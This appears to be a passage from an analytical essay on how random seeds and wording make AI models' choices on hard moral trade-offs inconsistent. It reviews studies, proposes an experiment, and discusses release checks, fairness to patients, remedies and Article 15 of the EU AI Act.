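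GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 86.6%. Two different models disagreed on 29% of cases on average, so verdicts varied much more between models than between repeated answers from the same model. However, the researchers used a fairly low sampling temperature of 0.4, which makes repeated answers more alike.

The verdicts also depended on how the researchers presented a case. Changing a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the same question. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict altered 22.8%, although the story stayed the same. A forecaster who knew the facts of a case but not its presentation would therefore often be wrong.

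Most of the instability was in ambiguous cases. Changes to the story altered 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of verdicts that the other person was at fault. In one ambiguous case, a man had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. After the story's ending was changed from him asking whether he had done anything wrong to him asserting that he hadn't, three models blamed him.

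The researchers also asked each model about 200 cases fifteen times and measured how varied its answers were. Cases with more varied answers were more likely to change verdict after an edit, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 (the abstract gives a higher range). One would expect this if small margins cause the instability. The study did not include factual questions of similar ambiguity, so it cannot show whether moral conflict adds to the instability.

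Repeated answers to questions about healthcare were less uniform. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put each question to 19 model configurations ten times. The median share of a model's answers that matched its most common one ranged from 63% to 84% across questions. The study compares this with a chance level of 20% on its five-point scales, which is too low because the most common of ten random answers would usually appear more than twice.

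*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) found that eight models chose more consistently between dissimilar values than between similar ones, across 366,120 forced choices. Each choice came in five versions that told the story differently, and a model picked the same side in all five between 57% and 69% of the time. Agreement was nearly complete when pleasure conflicted with concern for everyone's welfare, which are far apart on a standard map of human values, possibly because people rarely find it hard to put others' welfare above pleasure and so the preference is strong. Agreement was lowest for values that the study treats as neighbours, such as security and concern for everyone's welfare. The study also reports that every model had a stable majority answer, but at least three of five answers must agree when there are only two options.

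Chawla and colleagues compared questions about values with questions of fact. They gave seven open models four tasks, each with 50 items, and asked about every pair of items. The two values tasks were to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit and which of two jokes was funnier. The two factual tasks were to choose the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. They used four wordings, both orders of each pair and random labels, and repeated every question.

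They first tested whether each model had a single ranking with random noise. Let p(i, j) be the probability that the model picks i over j. If p(i, j) and p(j, k) are both at least 0.5, a single ranking with independent noise requires

p(i, k) ≥ the larger of p(i, j) and p(j, k).

GPT-OSS 20B violated this condition in the moral task. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations remained statistically significant for every model and task when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

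A mixture of rankings can produce such cycles, just as a group of voters can produce a circular majority even if each voter's preferences are consistent. Chawla and colleagues therefore estimated the effective number of rankings behind each model's choices. This number is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the choices, and it rises as other rankings gain influence. Averaged over the seven models, it was 2.8 for the moral dilemmas, 2.4 for half-lives, 2.3 for city populations and 2.0 for jokes. Four of the 28 estimates are less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge well.

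Conflicting values cannot be the only reason a model behaves as if it had several rankings, because a model can also do so when comparing city populations, which is a question of fact. The number of rankings varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while OLMo 3 7B had nearly five for city populations and 2.4 for the moral dilemmas. This number does not measure how often answers vary, because a model with one ranking can still choose almost at random between items it ranks close together.

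### The missing experiment

The studies of value conflicts measured different kinds of variation.

| Study | What it compares | Treatment of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | People, reward models and language models | Same pairs of replies for all |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models from four developers, and models from the same developer | Same request for every model |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Repeated samples, and four developers' models | Varied, with its effect measured separately |
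| *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* | Repeated samples | Fixed within each condition |
| *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* | Different tellings of one choice | Varied on purpose |
| *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* | Repeated samples, and OpenAI's models | Several wordings |
| Chawla and colleagues | Repeated samples | Four wordings, both orders |

None of them compares models that differ only in their random seed, and none matches hard choices with other choices of equal difficulty. So none can show whether the seed matters more when options are incommensurable.

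The experiment would be pointless for an agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum. Suppose one agent chooses organ allocation rules by their scores for lives saved and fairness, and another chooses sales plans by the revenue of two shops. If the numbers, weights and seeds are the same, both networks perform the same arithmetic and choose the corresponding options, even though the two shops' revenues share a scale and lives and fairness do not.

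The experiment would be informative for a language model that learns from people's judgements, because people may judge hard choices less consistently than easy ones.

1. Researchers collect several hundred pairs of options on which people report no preference, even after a small improvement to one option. They also collect questions with a single scale, such as which of two routes is faster.
2. They force people to choose, then match each hard choice with a single-scale question that divided people equally and has a similar length.
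3. They fine-tune one model on these forced choices with 20 different seeds, keeping everything else the same.
4. They put new matched questions to all 20 models, in both orders and several wordings, with random sampling turned off.
5. They compare how often two models disagree in each group.

If the models' answers differed more on the hard choices, the researchers would need to check whether smaller margins were the cause. They could estimate each question's margin from a separate set of training runs and repeat the comparison on questions with similar margins. They should report both results, because hard choices might make the answers differ more by shrinking the margins, and matching the margins would hide that effect.

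The same 20 models would answer every question, so an unusual training run could affect hundreds of answers at once. Adding more questions would not make up for having too few seeds.

The crossed design described earlier would test the remaining part of the argument if it also varied the stated priority between the values. Changing that priority within the admissible range should reverse many of the hard choices but leave the single-scale answers mostly unchanged, even if both groups varied equally with the seed.

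## What this means for relying on such systems

Suppose a health authority tests an agent that chooses organ rules with a weight of 0.50 on lives saved. In all 1,000 trials, the agent picks rule B over rule A. The developer later retrains the agent with the same objective weight but a new seed. With the seed errors of 0.02 assumed earlier, the new agent has a 36% chance of picking A. The earlier trials do not lower that chance, because they all tested network parameters that retraining has since replaced.

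### What an average score misses

Developers usually compare a new model with the old one by its average score, which can hide such reversals. If the old and new agents each face the same 100 decisions like the one between A and B, each with its own independent errors, both pick the option like A in about 36 of them, but not the same 36. About 23 decisions switch from A to B and another 23 from B to A. About 46 decisions are therefore reversed, while the average scores for lives saved and fairness hardly change.

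Companies call such changes churn. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that churn without a gain in accuracy can needlessly disrupt the systems people build around a model. For example, a hospital that had arranged its transport to suit rule B would have to rearrange it for no medical reason.

### Checks before a release

A developer can look for reversals by testing each release on the same set of hard cases, such as 300 choices on which people report no preference even after a small improvement to one option. The set has to stay out of the training data. It should also include some easy pairs, such as A against its improved version, A+. Unlike picking A over B in a hard case, picking A over A+ is a mistake.

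Two models trained with the same recipe will disagree on some of these cases, so the developer needs to measure that disagreement first. Suppose two runs of the old recipe disagree on 12% of the cases. If runs of the new recipe disagree with runs of the old one on 13%, the update has probably added little disagreement. If they disagree on 30%, something other than the random seed has changed. The direction of the switches may help explain it. If nearly all of them go from B to A, the new recipe in effect gives more weight to lives saved, whatever weight the engineers wrote down.

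The developer should report rates, such as "18 of 50 training runs produced an agent that chose A", because "the agent chose B" describes only one run. These rates also help to predict how the model's successor will choose. A buyer also needs to know how often the released model changes its answer when someone repeats or rewords the question, because that rate describes the model in use now.

A developer who can afford only one training run per recipe can still list the cases on which the new model differs from the old one, but the list won't show whether the random seed or the change in recipe caused the differences. Customers can also run the fixed set of cases themselves every few weeks, which may reveal that a provider has put a different model behind the same name.

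These checks may matter in court. Zhou and colleagues say liability for harm depends on whether any available and diligent method could have predicted it. A developer who could have compared several runs but tested only one might struggle to argue that a reversal was unforeseeable.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of tests based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its twelve measures fall into four groups.

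| Group | What the measures record | Do they need a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success on repeated attempts, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Only the first |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change and when the instruction has new wording | Yes |
| Predictability | Match between stated confidence and success, higher confidence in successes than in failures, and a score that combines the two | Yes |
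| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule, and severity of the breaches | No, but they need a list of rules |

Outcome consistency is the most useful of these for hard choices. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if five attempts all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. In one of the researchers' examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request three times out of five, which gives a score of 0.04. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, because five attempts cannot split evenly. For a hard choice, a developer can let p be the share of attempts in which the agent chooses A and compute the score without an answer key.

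The robustness measures have the same weakness as an average score. They divide the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent that solved 50 of 100 tasks, then a different 50 after someone reworded the instructions, would get a perfect robustness score.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks, such as web research, from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model tried every task five times, with random sampling turned off where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five ways and made the models' tools fail at random.

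Accuracy improved much more than reliability over those two years. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Models often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Recent models gave more accurate confidence estimates and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

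Twenty-six customer-service tasks are a small sample, and the researchers used only one software setup for each test. More importantly for updates, the "different random seeds" in their repeated runs affect only how a trained model answers, so the results do not show how much a retrained copy of any of the 15 models would differ.

A model that is always right is automatically consistent, but current models are far from that point, so Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Hard choices have no single right answer, so even perfect models could disagree on them, and reliability would still need its own measure.

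They recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to live use, with stricter levels where nobody reviews its output. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They also warn that developers could raise consistency and safety scores without fixing the underlying faults.

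### Fairness to the person affected

Suppose a patient lives in a region that does well under rule B and badly under rule A. The authority updates its agent, the new agent picks A, and she loses her chance of a transplant. Neither her illness nor the values at stake have changed, and with a different random seed she might have kept her chance. The authority cannot give her a reason for the change because none exists, and this is the main argument for calling such a decision unfair.

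A hidden seed also makes it easy to cheat. A developer who privately favours A could train five agents, with an 89% chance that at least one would pick A. The developer could then release that agent and present its choice as the neutral result of training.

However, if A and B are incommensurable, the patient was not entitled to B. The authority could have deliberately adopted A without choosing a worse rule. She can reasonably ask it to choose without improperly favouring anyone. A consistent rule can do this by weighting the objectives the same way for everyone, and an open lottery can do it by giving the options known chances.

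This defence applies only to hard choices. When equally accurate models disagree about whether someone will commit another crime, as in the COMPAS data, one of them is wrong about that person. An epistemicist, who thinks that A or B may really be better, would say something similar about hard choices.

A random seed is also a poor way to hold a lottery between A and B. The errors that make 36% of runs choose A over B also make 24% of runs choose A over A+, although A+ is better on both objectives. A lottery between A and B alone would avoid that mistake. The odds are also unknown unless the developer has trained many agents.

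A single seed can also settle many decisions at once. Suppose a group of patients has an even chance of losing each of ten decisions. If the authority draws separately each time, the group has about a 0.1% chance of losing all ten. If one seed settles all ten the same way, the chance is 50%. The problem grows if other authorities use the same model, because the same kinds of patient may then lose under every authority.

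### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is for the developer to fix the objective weights and publish them, since it has already chosen them. If the options are few and their scores are known, a simple formula can then rank them without a neural network or a random seed. If a network has to learn the scores, its errors remain. Those errors would matter less at a weight of 0.40, but that does not justify choosing that weight.

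Publication does create political difficulties, because people can object to a number they can see. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) regard such objections as useful. They extend Ruth Chang's account of hard choices from one person to groups with different interests and unequal power. They argue that developers should not settle these choices for the people affected, but should make public commitments about how a system will work and treat dissent as evidence that its specification may need to change.

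A more technical remedy is to train models in a way that makes them agree. Eaton and colleagues consider two models, f₁ and f₂, which separate developers train on independent samples from the same source. They measure disagreement as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions:

D(f₁, f₂) = E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²].

Their method imagines a third model that predicts the average of the two. If "error" means average squared error, then

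D(f₁, f₂) = 2 × (error of f₁ + error of f₂ − 2 × error of the average).

For example, suppose the true value is 0.5 and the models predict 0.6 and 0.4. Each has a squared error of 0.01, and their average has none, so D is 0.04. Averaging two models whose predictions are far apart greatly reduces the error. If no similar model could do much better than these two, their average cannot either, so their predictions must be close together.

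One application is stacking, which trains k models and combines their predictions by regression. If R_k is the expected error of the combination, the expected disagreement between two independently built combinations is at most

4 × (R_k − R_2k).

If the error falls from 0.050 with 10 models to 0.048 with 20, the expected disagreement between two combinations of 10 models is at most 0.008, or four times the drop in error. A developer can therefore keep doubling the number of models until the error nearly stops falling, even if it is still high. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks, for decision trees of limited depth and for gradient boosting, which adds models one at a time to correct the remaining errors. They also show that the factor of 4 cannot in general be smaller.

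The neural-network result holds only if each developer comes close to the lowest error any network of that size could achieve, which normally means searching over network designs as well as training one. Both developers must also draw data from the same distribution, so the theorem does not cover a model updated on data from a changed population.

Even when these conditions hold, the method helps least with near-ties. If one model puts B ahead by 0.010 and another puts A ahead by 0.010, the squared difference is only 0.0004, but the models choose different rules. To guarantee a typical difference of 0.01 or less through stacking, a developer would need enough models that doubling their number lowered the error by no more than 0.000025. A small average difference can also hide large disagreements on a few unusual cases. The developer would have to train many extra models, and the closest decisions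 might still reverse.

Open randomisation costs almost nothing per decision, and Wang describes it as faster, cheaper and perhaps fairer than the alternatives. To make it open, an authority would publish the odds and record each draw. It would still have to decide which options to include, and therefore which objective weights are admissible. Entropy regularisation cannot replace open randomisation because it also adds randomness to easy choices. The main drawback of open randomisation is that nobody could predict the result of a single draw.

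According to Wang, Chang thinks that machines meant to share our values and choose for us should face hard choices too, and that they should then stop and wait for human input. A person can deliberate, give reasons and take responsibility. The agent would first have to recognise that the choice is hard, perhaps by checking whether an ensemble of scorers agrees, and someone would then have to make time to decide.

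Wang objects that this fails where decisions are fast or frequent. If a car's planner chose a trajectory ten times a second and 1% of the choices were hard, the driver would have to resolve one every ten seconds on average, which would defeat the purpose of automation. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses.

Deferring to a person may not help even when there is plenty of time. Zhou and colleagues warn that having a person in the loop may create a false sense of security. If a busy official approves whatever option the agent lists first, deferral adds delay but no judgement. Officials can also be less predictable than the agent. The undecided official from the earlier example picks A 42% of the time, while an agent with a weight of 0.40 and small training errors almost always picks B.

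### Livers and cars

In liver allocation, deferring to people is practical if they choose the rule and not each recipient. Wang reports that Bertsimas and colleagues (2020) simulated seven distribution schemes and could discard any policy that another one dominated. They left the choice among the remaining policies to the policy community, which can take months to decide because it does not have to choose again for every liver.

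If the chosen rule is a published formula, the same inputs always give the same ranking, and no random seed affects it. The patients are still subject to a disputed trade-off, but they know what it is and whom to challenge. If the authority later replaced the formula with a trained network, the network would need the release checks described above.

Driving is different because the car has to choose constantly. Wang notes that much of the research on tuning a planner's objective weights aims to find ranges that work reliably across driving conditions. A range can work reliably without being ethically justified. Some writers think the real ethical problem of automated driving is how cars distribute small risks in ordinary traffic, not how they act in rare emergencies.

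People can set priorities in advance even though they cannot decide each trajectory. A regulator could consult the public on how to share risk between passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, and engineers could then tune the planner within the resulting limits. Some conflicts between objectives don't need such a debate. In Wang's example, a car should never take a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian to arrive slightly sooner.

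An update to a self-driving vehicle's planner could leave the total number of accidents unchanged while moving some of the risk from passengers to cyclists. This shift would not be visible in any single journey, so a release check should report the risk to each group, as well as the cases in which the new version picks a different trajectory.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems that achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and how the developer measured them. The Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the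 art.

On a natural reading, the words "in those respects" require steady accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not the same decision every time. A retrained agent that was as accurate as before could reverse its earlier decisions in many hard cases and still comply. A regulator might reply that such reversals show a lack of robustness, because the systems should also withstand errors, inconsistencies and faults. The article also refers to "any other relevant performance metrics" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*), which might include a measure of reversed decisions.

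Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment of 8 July 2026. They explained that technical standards and national systems for checking compliance were late, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists product laws.

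High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their designs change significantly after it. It is unclear whether retraining would count as a significant design change. An agent retrained with the same architecture, objective weights and recipe but a new seed arguably has the same design, although nearly half of its closest decisions could reverse. The amendment requires high-risk systems meant for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs stay the same.
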